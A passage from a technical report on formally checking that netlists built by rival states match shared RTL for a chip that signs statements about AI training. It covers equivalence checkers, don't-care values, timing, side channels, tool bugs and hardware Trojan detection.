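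Checkers therefore simplify the miter before they check its output. They simulate both halves on random inputs to find internal wires whose values match every time. Starting from the inputs, they use the solver to try to prove each suspected match, and merge the two wires if it holds. After enough merging, little may be left to prove at the output. Engineers call this SAT sweeping, and ABC, the logic program inside Yosys, has a widely used version.

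### From one tick to every later tick

The table has only one column for q, so it assumes that both chips held the same q before the tick. The checker justifies this assumption by induction. If both chips reset q to 0, their registers agree at the start. The table shows that if the registers agree at one tick, they also agree at the next, so they agree at every later tick.

The argument for a whole chip has the same two parts, which van Eijk's *Sequential Equivalence Checking without State Space Traversal* sets out for any group of paired signals. Every pair must match at reset, and if all pairs match now, they must all match after the next tick, whatever the inputs. A wrong pair makes one of these steps fail, so nobody has to trust the pairing itself. Registers with no reset value complicate the first step. In that case, EQY, Yosys's companion checker, proves only a one-way relation between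 netlist and source, as YosysHQ's *Equivalence and X-Propagation* explains.

The second step can raise false alarms, because it covers every combination of register values, including some that the chip never reaches. For example, a counter might run 0, 1, 2 and back to 0. If a synthesis program relied on the counter never holding 3, the netlist might behave differently from the source when the counter starts at 3. The solver would report this harmless difference.

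A common remedy is k-induction, which assumes agreement over several ticks in a row before proving the next one. No earlier tick leads to the value 3, so a two-tick history rules it out. The built-in induction command in Yosys considers up to four ticks by default, according to YosysHQ's *Equivalence checking*. Another approach is to merge more signals. *Toward Exhaustive Sequential Redundancy Removal* (Dureja, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for gates that behave alike in all the states a design can reach, even if they would differ in others.

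Engineers can also add a constraint, such as "the counter never holds 3". *Using Model Checking to Prove Constraints of Combinational Equivalence Checking* describes how to prove such constraints with a separate formal tool. Between rivals, this proof is essential because the building state could persuade inspectors to assume that a bus never carries a certain value. The equivalence check would then skip that value, and a Trojan could use it as a trigger.

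### Checking a SKY130 netlist with EQY

EQY comes from YosysHQ, the company behind Yosys. In the tutorial *New Open Source Design Verification Tools from YosysHQ*, Engelhardt uses EQY to check a SKY130 netlist of spm, a small multiplier that receives one of its two numbers a bit at a time. OpenLane, which runs Yosys, OpenROAD and other tools in sequence, produced the netlist. Engelhardt takes it from the folder of final results, so the check covers changes from place-and-route as well as synthesis.

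A netlist names its cells but doesn't define what they do, so EQY needs a model of each one. SkyWater's kit includes models for simulators, but Yosys cannot read them without changes. Engelhardt's colleague Jannis Harder wrote a script to adapt them. It selects the purely functional version of each model, removes the simulated delays and assumes that the power supply is always good. It also turns the truth tables that define many of the cells into ordinary logic. The script could not convert a few models of storage elements automatically, so it replaces them with handwritten versions.

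Inspectors should read those handwritten models closely, because a mistake in the model of a flip-flop could invalidate the proof for every register that uses it. They would need to repeat this review for each kit. In 2026, the developer zhaoxueyan1 proposed in *feat* that Yosys-based checks of both the synthesised and the routed netlist be added to a design flow for ICsprout's process. The test case was a small circuit that computes greatest common divisors.

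The user describes the check in a short text file. One section, *gold*, loads the source, and another, *gate*, loads the netlist and the adapted cell models. A third section holds commands that apply to both. One of these commands treats resets as taking effect only on clock ticks, so the proof does not cover a reset that arrives between ticks. The last sections list the proof methods. EQY first tries Yosys's own SAT solver on each piece and, if the result is inconclusive, tries a second tool with a different solver.

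EQY first removes module boundaries that exist in only one of the two designs. It pairs wires by name, cuts both designs at the pairs, and groups closely related fragments into partitions. It then proves the partitions one by one. Engelhardt says this scales much better than a single miter around the whole design. It also makes problems easier to locate, since a stuck partition shows which part of the design is causing them.

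Name matching can go wrong if another synthesis program has reused a name for a different signal. The user can then write matching rules by hand. Synthesis may also change a state machine's state codes, for example from 00, 01 and 10 to 001, 010 and 100. YosysHQ's *Reference for .eqy file format* describes a section of the file for listing the old and new codes side by side. If nobody knows the new codes, the user can leave the state registers unpaired and ask EQY to prove the whole state machine at once over several ticks.

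### What makes a proof hard

Multipliers are the best-known obstacle. A bit in the middle of a product depends on many input bits through long chains of XOR gates, and two multipliers with different internal structures may have few matching wires that a checker could merge. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report that modern SAT solvers could not prove within 12 hours that two 16-bit multipliers have the same middle output.

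A different method took four minutes. It assigns each input a chosen probability of being 1 and calculates the probability that the output is 1. With 1/3 for a and 1/5 for b, a NAND gate gives 14/15 and a NOR gate gives 8/15. Each of the 16 possible functions of two inputs gives a different fraction, so two circuits with the same fraction compute the same function. However, memory use doubles with each extra input, and in the researchers' tests the method failed on pieces with 36 inputs or more. The researchers' checker chooses between the two methods for each pair of wires, depending on how many XOR chains it finds. On 50 industrial arithmetic circuits, it proved 23 more than ABC did.

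A checker can also use algebra, writing each gate as a polynomial whose variables are each 0 or 1. AND becomes ab, NOT becomes 1 − a, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. In the worked example, the source gives ab + q − 2abq. Netlist B has 1 − ab after the NAND, and applying the XNOR to that also gives ab + q − 2abq. The difference is zero, which proves the two equal. *RTLREX (2026)*, which describes a program that reconstructs readable RTL from netlists, uses this kind of algebra where the usual solvers fail on multiplication. If the program still can't settle a direct comparison, it builds an intermediate circuit and proves that it matches each side.

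Algebraic checkers can run out of memory on a multiplier that synthesis has heavily rewritten, because their polynomials grow too large. Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *ReVEAL*, tested such checkers on sets of 64 optimised multipliers, with an hour for each. The best one solved between 39 and 55 per set. Their own program uses a neural network to guess the multiplier's internal arrangement, then uses SAT solvers to compare the multiplier with a reference of that type already proved correct. It proved 255 of 256 multipliers of 64 and 128 bits. One comparison took 3 seconds when the program had the right type of final adder and 5,083 seconds when it had a wrong one, and wrong guesses about an earlier stage led to timeouts.

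The two states wouldn't need a neural network for this, because the building state can tell inspectors which multiplier its tools chose. Inspectors can safely use the hint even if they distrust its source, because a false hint may waste their time but cannot make two different circuits pass. The states could also avoid the problem by choosing a multiplier that processes one bit per tick, like spm. It has little logic between its registers, so each piece is easy to prove. It would make signatures slower, but that may not matter much for a chip that signs only occasional statements.

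Some synthesis programs move registers across logic to raise the clock speed, which engineers call retiming. For example, the source might compute a AND b and store the result in one register, while the netlist stores a and b in two registers and then combines them, so no register in the netlist matches the one in the source. Van Eijk's method pairs the source's register with the wire that leaves the netlist's AND gate, and the induction then works as before. On a standard set of benchmark circuits, the method proved equivalence for all but two despite heavy optimisation, although on average only 54 percent of the source's signals had a partner in the netlist. It never passes circuits that differ, but it can fail to prove that two circuits are equivalent when they are.

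If a synthesis program can retime and rewrite a circuit any number of times, checking that the result matches the original is PSPACE-complete, a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder than those SAT solvers handle. Records of the program's steps can make the proof manageable again, but for a slow verification chip, the states would do better to forbid retiming.

Clock gating saves power by stopping the clock to registers that don't need to change. In the source, a counter might store a new value only when *enable* is 1. In the netlist, the counter's flip-flops may have no such condition, because a special cell blocks their clock whenever *enable* is 0. A checker that treats every flip-flop as storing a value at every tick will report a mismatch. It can avoid this by modelling each gated flip-flop as an ordinary one that reloads its old value while the clock is off.

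OpenROAD's flow scripts configure Yosys to treat clock-gating cells as black boxes, ignoring their contents. Inspectors would need full models of those cells, because a clock gate that closed at the wrong moment could make the chip miss arithmetic operations it should count. Leaving out clock gating would remove the problem but increase power use somewhat.

Scan chains help the factory test finished chips. A selector in front of each flip-flop lets a tester connect all the flip-flops into one long line, shift values in, run the clock and shift the results out. These connections may be missing from the source, so engineers commonly tell the checker to ignore them or to hold the scan-enable pin at 0, which keeps scan mode off. Eternal Learning's *Logical Equivalence Check*, a set of notes on Cadence's checker, describes a separate file for such settings.

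If inspectors turn scan mode off for the equivalence check, the proof covers only normal operation. In scan mode, anyone with access to the pins might be able to shift out the signing key. If inspectors turn it off by holding the scan pin at 0, the checker still examines all the logic between the pin and the selectors, but holding an internal wire at 0 hides whatever drives that wire, which could be a Trojan that turns on scan mode by itself. The two states should either put the scan chain in the shared RTL, with logic that erases the key before scan mode starts, or leave the scan chain out.

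### Reading a failure, a timeout or an unmatched register

YosysHQ's *EQY Output Directory Format* says that EQY creates a file called PASS if it proves the whole design and one called FAIL otherwise. FAIL can therefore mean either a real difference or an unfinished proof. To find out which, inspectors have to check each partition's result, which is PASS, FAIL, UNKNOWN or ERROR.

YosysHQ's *Getting Started* demonstrates a failed check by comparing the source of NERV, a very simple 32-bit processor, before and after an engineer merged its separate shift circuits into one. The new version contains a deliberate mistake, reading six bits of the shift distance instead of the five the processor's rules call for. EQY finds the fault in 18 seconds. Of 44 partitions, only the one that computes the result of an instruction fails. The recorded example shifts the hexadecimal number E0000000 left by a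 distance whose lowest five bits mean 2 and lowest six bits mean 34. The correct answer is 80000000, but the faulty version gives 0. After the mistake is corrected, EQY proves the two versions equivalent in 21 seconds.

Inspectors who get such an example should replay it in a simulator, starting from reset. If the netlist gives a wrong output, they have found either a bug in the building state's tools or a deliberate change. They can't tell which from the proof, but either is reason to reject the netlist. If the example starts from a state that the chip can't reach, it may be a false alarm.

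EQY can also raise false alarms when it partitions the design so that a partition lacks logic needed for the proof. For example, a XOR b is always 1 if b is the inverse of a, but EQY cannot prove this in a partition that receives a and b as unrelated inputs. The user can merge that partition with the one that produces the two signals, or add the source's definition of a signal to the partition that uses it.

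If an equivalence checker times out, it has shown neither that the netlist matches the source nor that it differs. *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs (2025)* warns that checkers may fail to finish on large designs with many registers. In ordinary engineering, a team might accept one unproved block after extra simulation. Here the building state could have put a Trojan in that block because it was hard to prove, so the inspecting state should not accept the netlist until every partition passes. It can try other solvers, longer inductions, smaller partitions or an intermediate circuit. If those fail, it can ask its rival to synthesise the block again with fewer optimisations. The agreement should oblige the building state to comply, since inspectors would otherwise have to choose between accepting an unproved block and accusing their rival without evidence.

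An unmatched register usually has an innocent explanation, such as synthesis merging or deleting registers, or a flip-flop storing the inverse of the source's value. A register that exists only in the netlist deserves more attention, because a Trojan triggered by a sequence of events needs storage to track that sequence. EQY saves the names it tries to match and the resulting pairs, so inspectors can list the unmatched registers and ask the building state to explain each one. Setting the tools to preserve every register and its name would keep that list short.

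### Commercial checkers and the reach of the open ones

Chip companies mostly rely on commercial checkers to compare RTL with netlists, and Zhu and colleagues name Synopsys's Formality and Cadence's Conformal as the main products. Their biggest practical advantage is that they can use information from the synthesis program. Synopsys's *Formality Equivalence Checking and Interactive ECO* explains that the company's synthesis tools write a file listing the names they changed, the registers they altered and the types of multiplier they built. Formality uses this file to guide its proof, and Synopsys says Formality verifies every entry directly or indirectly. The file is readable text, so inspectors could study it too. Formality also handles clock gating and test inputs automatically, and it tabulates the inputs that expose a failure so that engineers can spot a pattern.

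Both companies also sell tools that compare RTL with transistor circuits, and Synopsys's tool covers memories too. Such a tool could help with the SRAM blocks, which a cell-level check cannot examine. Cadence's *Conformal Smart LEC* can spread the work over hundreds of processors, but Cadence acknowledges that large designs and aggressive synthesis can lead to long runs and sometimes to inconclusive results.

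| | EQY | kepler-formal | Formality | Conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Registers that synthesis changed | User writes matching rules or proves over several ticks | Must keep their positions and names | Synthesis program supplies a list of changes | Pairs registers automatically |
| Documented scale | Small 32-bit processors | Maker says large designs, without giving sizes | Commercial chips | Commercial chips, with work spread over hundreds of processors |

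Much less has been published about open tools. Engelhardt lists one larger example that comes with EQY. It checks the netlist that a commercial synthesis program produced for PicoRV32, a small 32-bit processor. The examples for SKY130 and ICsprout's process are smaller still. lowRISC's *Open source correctness proof for Ibex* reports a more demanding proof with open tools, which took less than 45 minutes on a good computer. It shows, with some caveats, that Ibex, another 32-bit processor, follows the official definition of its instruction set. But the proof compares source code with a specification, not with a netlist.

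Sauter and colleagues present step-by-step verification as a benefit of open tools but report no equivalence check for Basilisk. MLEM, the smaller demonstration chip, has standard cells equivalent to about 102,000 NAND gates, less than a tenth of Basilisk's total.

Open design flows have both added and removed support for these checks. OpenLane's *Remove LEC* records the deletion of its built-in equivalence check. LibreLane, OpenLane's successor, includes a comparison of RTL and netlist with EQY, according to a guide by ocdcpro. OpenROAD's scripts can optionally check the step that adjusts cells to fix timing. In May 2026, Cohen's *global LEC check* proposed extending that check to everything between the synthesised netlist and the final one.

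Cohen co-founded keplertech, which is developing an open checker for larger designs. Tessolve's *Noam Cohen*, a talk summary, says that open chip design long lacked a checker for designs of modern size and that keplertech's can handle large designs in reasonable time. keplertech's *kepler-formal* says the checker compares only the logic between registers and requires the registers to keep their positions and names.

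Those limits are acceptable for place-and-route, which normally leaves registers unchanged. Inspectors could therefore split the proof in two, using EQY to compare the shared RTL with the synthesised netlist and kepler-formal to compare that netlist with the final one. MLEM would be a sensible design to try this on before either state commits to a chip.

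## When two netlists both pass but still differ

The chain of proofs between the two chips assumes that if both netlists match the shared RTL, they match each other. This is true only if the RTL defines every value. Where the RTL leaves a value undefined, each side's synthesis program may choose 0 or 1, and the equivalence check accepts either.

### An unused state in the signing unit

Suppose the chip's signing unit stores its state in a two-bit register. State 00 means the unit is idle, 01 means it is hashing a statement, and 10 means it is signing the result. State 11 is unused. A signal called *sign* switches on the signing circuit, and the designers marked its value in state 11 as "don't care", written x in Verilog.

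| State | Meaning | *sign* in the shared RTL | *sign* in netlist A | *sign* in netlist B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | Hashing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Signing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | Unused | x | 0 | 1 |

Netlist B needs no gate, because its *sign* is a copy of the left bit. Netlist A uses "left bit AND NOT right bit", perhaps because another part of the chip already computes it. Both netlists pass against the source, but a direct comparison would fail in state 11.

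In normal operation neither chip enters state 11. But a dip in the supply voltage might flip the left bit while the unit is hashing, turning 01 into 11. Chip A would leave the signing circuit off, while chip B would turn it on and sign an unfinished hash. Undefined states can also hide a Trojan's trigger. *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* (2021) describes a way to list these states from either the RTL or the netlist.

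Some undefined values come up in ordinary use. *The Dangers of Living with an X* (Turpin, 2003) describes a circuit with two inputs whose first output is undefined whenever the first input is 0. The second input can still be 0 or 1, so the source leaves two bits undefined and four different circuits fit it. A second output depends on the first. In two of the four circuits, the second output is 1 for one combination of inputs, and in the other two it is always 0. Two chips built from this source could therefore give different outputs for the same inputs.

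The synthesis program that Turpin describes replaces undefined values with fixed ones before it picks any cells, so changing only the kit would not alter those values. Changing the program or its version might. If Yosys works the same way, two states that run the same version with the same settings may never get different values, but their proofs would not guarantee this.

### What the one-way proof guarantees

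YosysHQ describes EQY's result as a refinement, meaning that the netlist can produce only output sequences that the source allows for the same inputs, though the source may allow others. If the source allows either 0 or 1, a netlist that always gives 0 and one that always gives 1 are both refinements. The two netlists are guaranteed to match only if the source allows exactly one output sequence for each input sequence.

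Registers without a reset have the same effect as don't-cares, because their starting values are unknown. *Sequential optimization in the absence of global reset* (Singhal, Pixley and colleagues, 2003) defines when one circuit with such registers can safely replace another. For every state in which the new circuit can start, and every finite input sequence, the old circuit must have some starting state that gives the same outputs. A circuit with 20 unreset registers can start in any of 2^20 states, or about a million. Chip A and chip B may start in different states, and so may two copies of chip A.

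Security rules proved for the source also hold for any netlist that refines it. If the states prove that the source never outputs the signing key, whatever values the undefined bits take, then neither netlist will output it. But refinement does not guarantee that the two chips' outputs will agree bit for bit. If an inspector reverses the check, loading the netlist as the reference and the source as the candidate, a correct netlist can fail because the source can do things that the netlist never does.

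EQY's handling of x could also let a wrong netlist pass. EQY treats x in the source as a third value beside 0 and 1, and where the source outputs x, it accepts any value from the netlist. Calculating with x can lose information. As Turpin points out, "a AND NOT a" is 0 whether a is 0 or 1, but a simulator gives x for the result when a is x. EQY could therefore accept a netlist that outputs 1 there, although no real value of a would produce it. A building state could exploit this, so the states should remove undefined values even where both chips' choices look harmless.

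### Three remedies and their costs

*The Simulation Semantics of Synthesisable Verilog* (2025) cites a count of eight situations in which undefined values arise. Registers without a reset are a common source, and the remedy is to reset every register. Singhal and colleagues explain that designers often don't do this because flip-flops with a reset are larger and slower, and the reset wire has to reach every one of them. These drawbacks are acceptable in a small, slow verification chip.

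Memory blocks generally have no reset, so a small circuit would have to write a value to each word after power-up. For IHP's 2,048-word block, this would take 2,048 ticks, or about 41 microseconds at 50 MHz. The circuit would have to skip the battery-backed words that hold the signing key. The shared RTL should also block the chip's outputs until the reset is complete, since Singhal and colleagues have seen real designs used before they were reset.

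The second remedy is to ban don't-cares from the shared RTL. In the signing unit, the designers would specify that in state 11 *sign* is 0 and the next state is idle. Synthesis could no longer pick whichever value needs fewer gates, so the chip may grow slightly, but formal checks get faster. Turpin reports that after ARM removed more than 5,500 undefined values from one processor core, an automatic search for unreachable code that had taken a weekend finished in under two hours.

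Inspectors should make these changes in the shared RTL, where both synthesis programs will read them, and not only inside the proof. YosysHQ's *setundef* documents a Yosys command that replaces every x with 0 and can give registers starting values. If inspectors use it to set a register without a reset to 0, the proof starts from 0, but the real chip can start from 0 or 1.

A synthesis program may still determine that the chip never reaches state 11 and again treat the outputs for that state as free to take any value. An equivalence check that covers every combination of register values will report the resulting difference between the netlists. Inspectors should treat it as a defect, not a false alarm, because a fault could put the chip in that state.

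The third remedy is to compare the two netlists directly. EQY accepts any two designs, so inspectors can load netlist A as the reference and netlist B as the candidate, each with its own kit's cell models. The checker from keplertech also takes two designs and a list of cell libraries. This proof is likely to be harder than comparing either netlist with the source, because each synthesis program has rewritten the logic differently and the netlists may share few internal signals. Both sides must also have kept their register names, and a mismatch does not show which netlist is at fault.

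If either netlist has registers without a reset, the checker also needs an assumption about their starting values. *RTL2RTL Formal Equivalence* (2014) suggests assuming that these registers start with the same values in both designs, but they may start differently in two real chips. The direct comparison is therefore most useful as a cross-check once every state value is defined.

Commercial checkers offer a similar safeguard, a strict mode that tries both 0 and 1 for each undefined bit in the source when comparing it with a netlist. Turpin recommends starting in this mode and accepting a difference only after proving that the chip can never reach the undefined value.

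### Timing limits at every temperature and voltage

An equivalence check treats time as a series of ticks and assumes that every signal settles before the next tick. In a real chip, gates and wires take time to respond. A flip-flop's input must be steady for a short period before each tick (the setup time) and after it (the hold time). If the input changes within this window, the flip-flop may store the wrong value or hover between 0 and 1, in which case the proof no longer describes what the chip does.

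Static timing analysis adds up the delays along every path between flip-flops and calculates the margin, or slack. LibreLane's *Achieving Timing Closure* gives the formulas, which come to:

setup slack = (clock period + skew − setup time) − latest arrival

hold slack = earliest arrival − (skew + hold time)

Skew is how much later a clock tick reaches the receiving flip-flop than the sending one. A path with negative slack fails timing. Slowing the clock increases setup slack, but hold slack does not depend on the clock period, so a chip with a hold failure can malfunction at any speed.

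Transistors switch more slowly when they are hot or their voltage is low, and both their speed and the resistance of the wires vary with manufacture. Engineers therefore repeat the analysis at several "corners", or combinations of these conditions. Slow corners usually give the worst setup slack and fast corners the worst hold slack, but VLSIDA's *Multi-corner timing analysis* warns that it is hard to predict which corner will be worst for a given design.

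LibreLane's *Timing Corners* lists three sets of transistor conditions and three wire models for SKY130, which make nine corners. Silicon Sprint AUC's *Module 4*, a tutorial on the open tools, analyses an AES encryption block at all nine, with a 25-nanosecond clock period. The table shows the smallest slack across the wire models.

| Transistors | Temperature | Voltage | Worst setup slack | Worst hold slack |
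|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100 °C | 1.60 V | 0.97 ns | 0.60 ns |
| Typical | 25 °C | 1.80 V | 8.23 ns | 0.22 ns |
| Fast | −40 °C | 1.95 V | 9.31 ns | 0.10 ns |

The block has no setup or hold failures, but its hold margin is small for something that will go into a larger chip. The tutorial adds two buffers to each of the two worst paths, which raises the smallest hold slack from 0.098 to 0.132 nanoseconds. A late repair like this changes the netlist, so inspectors must rerun the equivalence check. They should also confirm that the check ran, since LibreLane's *Built-in Flows and their Configuration Variables* lists its EQY step as off by default.

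The inspecting state can repeat the timing analysis with OpenSTA, the open program that comes with OpenROAD. OpenSTA needs the final netlist, the kit's table of cell delays for each corner, the constraints file, and the resistance and capacitance of every wire. Inspectors should calculate the wire values from the layout themselves instead of accepting their rival's file.

They should also check the constraints file line by line. The file can declare a path "false", meaning the chip never uses it, or allow a signal several ticks to arrive. The analysis does not check these statements, so a building state could declare a path false to hide a bit that goes wrong only when the chip is hot. The agreement could ban such exceptions or require a proof for each. LibreLane also recommends simulating the final netlist with its delays, which can reveal a path wrongly declared false.

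The delay tables come from the building state's foundry, so inspectors would need to measure test chips to confirm them. Even accurate tables cover only the analysed range of temperatures and voltages. A chip's owner might push it outside that range to cause errors, so the chip should stop signing when sensors in the enclosure detect such a change.

### Clock crossings and test modes

The AI chip will probably run on a different clock from the verification chip, so its signals can change at any moment, including just as the verification chip's clock ticks. Designers usually pass such a signal through a synchroniser, which is two flip-flops in a row. If the first flip-flop hovers between 0 and 1, it has a full clock cycle to settle before the second one reads it. It may settle on the old value or the new one, so chip A might record an event at tick 1,000 and chip B at tick 1,001. Both would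 be working correctly, so anyone comparing the chips in operation must allow for the difference.

A number with several bits needs more care. When a counter goes from 0111 to 1000, all four bits change, and a circuit on another clock could read any mixture of old and new bits. Designers can avoid this with a Gray code, in which only one bit changes at each step.

An equivalence check can miss all of this. YosysHQ's *Formal verification* describes an option that prepares a design for proof by assuming, without checking, that it has a single clock. Even a proof that models several clocks treats flip-flops as ideal parts that never hover between 0 and 1. Engineers instead estimate how often a synchroniser will fail, and AMD's *Clock Domain Crossing* (2026), part of a design manual, refers to a report of the mean time between failures. The states can limit the problem by running the verification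 chip on one clock and putting every crossing in a few small modules that both sides have reviewed.

The building state could describe those crossings in a common format that Accellera (2026), a chip-standards body, approved in March. Before then, engineers who changed tools had to translate the descriptions by hand or redo the analysis. Zhu and colleagues describe transactional equivalence for blocks that may take different numbers of ticks to finish. It compares the result of each complete operation and ignores the tick on which it arrives.

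Other test modes, such as a memory test or a debug port, can leave the same gap in the proof as scan mode. If the chips keep any of these modes, the shared RTL should describe them, and inspectors should repeat the proof with each one switched on.

### Power and electromagnetic leakage

A chip draws slightly more power when more of its wires change value, and the changing currents also produce a faint electromagnetic field. Someone who records either signal over many signatures may be able to work out the signing key. Here the likely attacker is the chip's owner, who could use the key to forge statements about its own AI training. The owner may also have built the chip, so it could have chosen a layout that leaks the key.

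A common defence is masking. To protect a key bit k, the chip picks a random bit m and stores m and k XOR m in place of k. Each stored bit looks random by itself. But if the same wire carries m and then k XOR m, it flips only when k is 1, whatever the value of m, and the flip shows up in the power use. *Rosita* (2019), which studies masked software, describes leaks of this kind and warns that glitches can also weaken masking. Glitches are brief false values that occur when a gate's inputs arrive at different times, so they depend on each chip's cells and wires.

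Synthesis can also undo the masking. XORing m with (k XOR m) gives k, so a tool that simplifies the logic may put the unmasked key bit back on a wire. The equivalence check would still pass, because the outputs are the same. Designers have to mark masked logic so that the tools don't simplify it, and inspectors should confirm that it survived in both netlists.

The states can look for leaks before manufacture. *RTL-PSC* (2019) estimates power leakage from the RTL by counting how often signals change, so both sides could run it once on the shared source. It reports that estimates become more accurate from RTL to netlist to layout, but take exponentially longer. *aLEAKator* (2025) covers formal verification of masked hardware and software, though any such proof depends on a model of how the circuit leaks.

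Good results for chip A are little evidence about chip B, so each needs its own measurements. In a standard test, inspectors record a chip's power use while it repeatedly processes one fixed input, then while it processes random inputs. A consistent difference between the two sets of recordings is a sign of leakage. Inspectors should repeat the test with an electromagnetic probe at several points above the chip, because a leak may be detectable only near certain wires.

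### What each party hands over

Each party should give the other these items for its own chip:

| Item | What the inspecting state does with it |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the shared RTL, with a hash of the files | Confirms that both sides started from the same source |
| Process kit, design scripts, and tool versions and settings | Reruns synthesis and place-and-route |
| Final netlist, including late timing repairs | Compares it with the shared RTL and with its own netlist |
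| Logic model of every cell | Loads it into the equivalence checker |
| List of registers that the tools renamed, merged, deleted or recoded | Pairs the registers and investigates any left over |
| List of remaining undefined values and unreset registers, with proof that none can affect an output | Checks each proof |
| Constraints file, with a proof for each timing exception | Reruns the timing analysis |
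| Cell delay tables for every corner, and rules for calculating wire resistance and capacitance | Reruns the timing analysis and compares the tables with measurements |
| Complete layout, including the cells' internal shapes | Calculates the wire values and compares the layout with the netlist |
| Description of every clock and reset crossing, in Accellera's format | Reviews each synchroniser and its estimated failure rate |
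| List of test modes and how to enter them | Repeats the equivalence check in each mode |
| Specification of each block behind a wrapper, with test results | Assesses the block separately |
| Leakage measurements and sample chips | Repeats the measurements on chips that it has picked |

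## How far the design tools must be trusted

A netlist from the building state could be wrong because its synthesis program has a bug or because someone deliberately altered the program. An equivalence check should catch the error in either case. But the checker is software too, and a fault in it could let a wrong netlist pass.

### Honest bugs in synthesis and routing

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in FPGA Synthesis Tools*, Herklotz and Wickerson (2020) tested five synthesis programs for FPGAs, which are chips that users can rewire after manufacture. Their tool, Verismith, writes random Verilog designs without undefined values, so each design has exactly one correct behaviour. It runs each design through a synthesis program and checks whether the resulting netlist is equivalent to the source. When a check fails, Verismith removes as much of the design as it can while the failure persists.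 When they tested this step on designs that had produced wrong netlists, half shrank to 11 lines or fewer.

| Program | Random designs | Wrong netlists |
|---|---|---|
| Yosys 0.8 | 26,400 | 7,164 (27%) |
| Yosys 0.9 | 26,400 | 611 (2.3%) |
| Vivado 2018.2 | 47,992 | 1,134 (2.4%) |
| XST 14.7 | 47,992 | 539 (1.1%) |
| Quartus Prime 19.2 | 80,300 | 0 |
| Quartus Prime Lite 19.1 | 43 | 17 (40%) |

These percentages are a poor way to rank the programs, because one bug can cause thousands of failures. All 17 failures in Quartus Prime Lite came from one function that converts numbers to signed form. After 18,000 processor hours, Herklotz and Wickerson had reported seven causes of wrong netlists (four in Yosys and three in Vivado), three crashes and a bug in a simulator. Yosys's developers fixed most of the Yosys bugs within a day.

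One of the Yosys bugs was in an optimisation that combines a multiplication with a shift. It affected a design that shifts the number 1 to the right by w × 6 places, where w has three bits. Verilog keeps only the lowest three bits of the product. If w is 4, the product is 24, or 11000 in binary, and its lowest three bits are 000, so the correct circuit does not shift and outputs 1. Yosys kept the whole product, so its circuit shifted by 24 places and output 0.

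Later testers kept finding bugs. *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs* describes a program that edits parts of a design that don't affect its outputs, so the old and new versions should behave alike after synthesis. In five months it found 15 bugs in Yosys, Vivado and Quartus, nine of which the developers confirmed as new. *Compiler Bugs Detection in Logic Synthesis Tools via Linear Upper Confidence Bound* (2025) reports 18 bugs in three months, including one in how Yosys handles zero-width signals. *Structural Mutation Based Differential Testing for FPGA Logic Synthesis Compilers* (2025) reports mostly crashes, which matter less here because a crash leaves the building state with no netlist to submit.

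Place-and-route programs also rewrite logic, and they can get it wrong. In *Finding and understanding bugs in FPGA place-and-route engines*, Cosgrove, Donaldson and Wickerson (2026) fed 57,316 random netlists to Vivado's place-and-route program. About 3.3 percent came out with different behaviour. They traced failures to two bugs, and AMD, which makes Vivado, has confirmed and fixed one. Their method compares netlists, so it would miss a mistake in the wiring, such as two signals that accidentally share a wire.

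All these tests used FPGA programs and odd random designs, so a plainly written verification chip would probably trigger fewer bugs. But Yosys uses the same source reader and many of the same optimisations for FPGAs and custom chips, so the states should expect an occasional wrong netlist even from an honest rival. If the inspecting state finds one, it can run the same version of Yosys with the same settings. If the same error appears, the likely cause is a bug in Yosys, and the inspectors can report it to the developers instead of accusing the building state.

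### Checking what the tools produce

Researchers have shown that altered design tools are a real threat. *SynFuzz* (2025) covers attacks through synthesis programs and the cell libraries they read. The inspecting state cannot rule out such changes by examining its rival's software, because the copy it examines may not be the one that made the netlist.

Another state can instead check every netlist, regardless of how the building state made it. Lööw (2021) explains in *Lutsig* that such a check removes the need to trust the translating program and leaves only the checker to trust. The building state could then use Yosys, a commercial program or a secret one of its own. A sound check will not pass a netlist that gives a wrong output for any permitted input sequence, whether the cause was a bug or sabotage.

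This works only if the inspecting state controls the checker. It should compile the checker from published source on its own computers and never accept a compiled copy from its rival. A state that also doubts its compiler can build the checker with two unrelated compilers and confirm that both copies give the same results.

An altered tool could still make the chip leak more of its signing key, and an equivalence check does not cover such leakage. Measuring leakage and rebuilding the netlist and layout each address part of that risk.

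### When synthesis and checking share a source reader

The defence is weaker if the building state uses Yosys to make the netlist, because YosysHQ describes EQY as a Yosys-based tool. Yosys would then read the shared RTL twice, once to make the netlist and once to check it. If it misread a line the same way both times, the faulty netlist would pass the check because EQY would be comparing it with the same misreading of the source.

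Herklotz and Wickerson faced this problem in their experiment because they used Yosys to prepare their equivalence checks. They could catch mistakes in optimisations that Yosys applies only during full synthesis, such as the one in the shift example, but they could have missed a mistake in how Yosys read the source.

*Translation Validation of SystemVerilog-to-SystemC RTL Conversion by Reading the Generated C++* (Kubavat, 2026) describes a case where this kind of error did escape. Kubavat wrote one program to translate SystemVerilog into SystemC, a C++ library for modelling hardware, and another to check the translations. One test design averaged two 8-bit numbers by adding them and shifting the sum right by one place. SystemVerilog drops the carry from the 8-bit sum, so 255 and 255 give 127. The C++ version calculated with 64 bits, kept the carry and gave 255. The checker passed the C++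 version because it interpreted the code by SystemVerilog's rules.

Kubavat found the error only by compiling and running the translations. Of 18 small test designs, just three worked correctly, and the checker had approved two of the faulty ones. Kubavat then rewrote the checker to follow C++'s rules and to use none of the translator's own code on the source side. However, both sides still relied on svlang, a SystemVerilog reader that Kubavat had also written. svlang had three bugs that the proofs could not detect, which Kubavat found by running the translations alongside Verilator, an open simulator with its own reader. The same runs exposed two bugs in Verilator.

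The two states could make a similar comparison before they synthesise anything. Yosys and svlang can both translate source text into Btor2, a simple circuit format that solvers accept. Inspectors could use a solver to prove that the two translations of the shared RTL match. Each version of the RTL would need this proof only once, because both states use the same text. If the proof succeeds, a misreading can remain only if both programs misread the text in the same way.

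Even independent readers can share a mistake or differ for good reasons, because Verilog is unclear in places. *The Simulation Semantics of Synthesisable Verilog* shows that the Verilog standard conflicts with common practice and with itself. *GI-RTL-Fuzz* (2026) describes a test in which a language model wrote 1,000 designs for three simulators, and the simulators differed on which code was legal. Verilator accepted several expressions that the other two rejected, and Icarus Verilog rejected a valid block.

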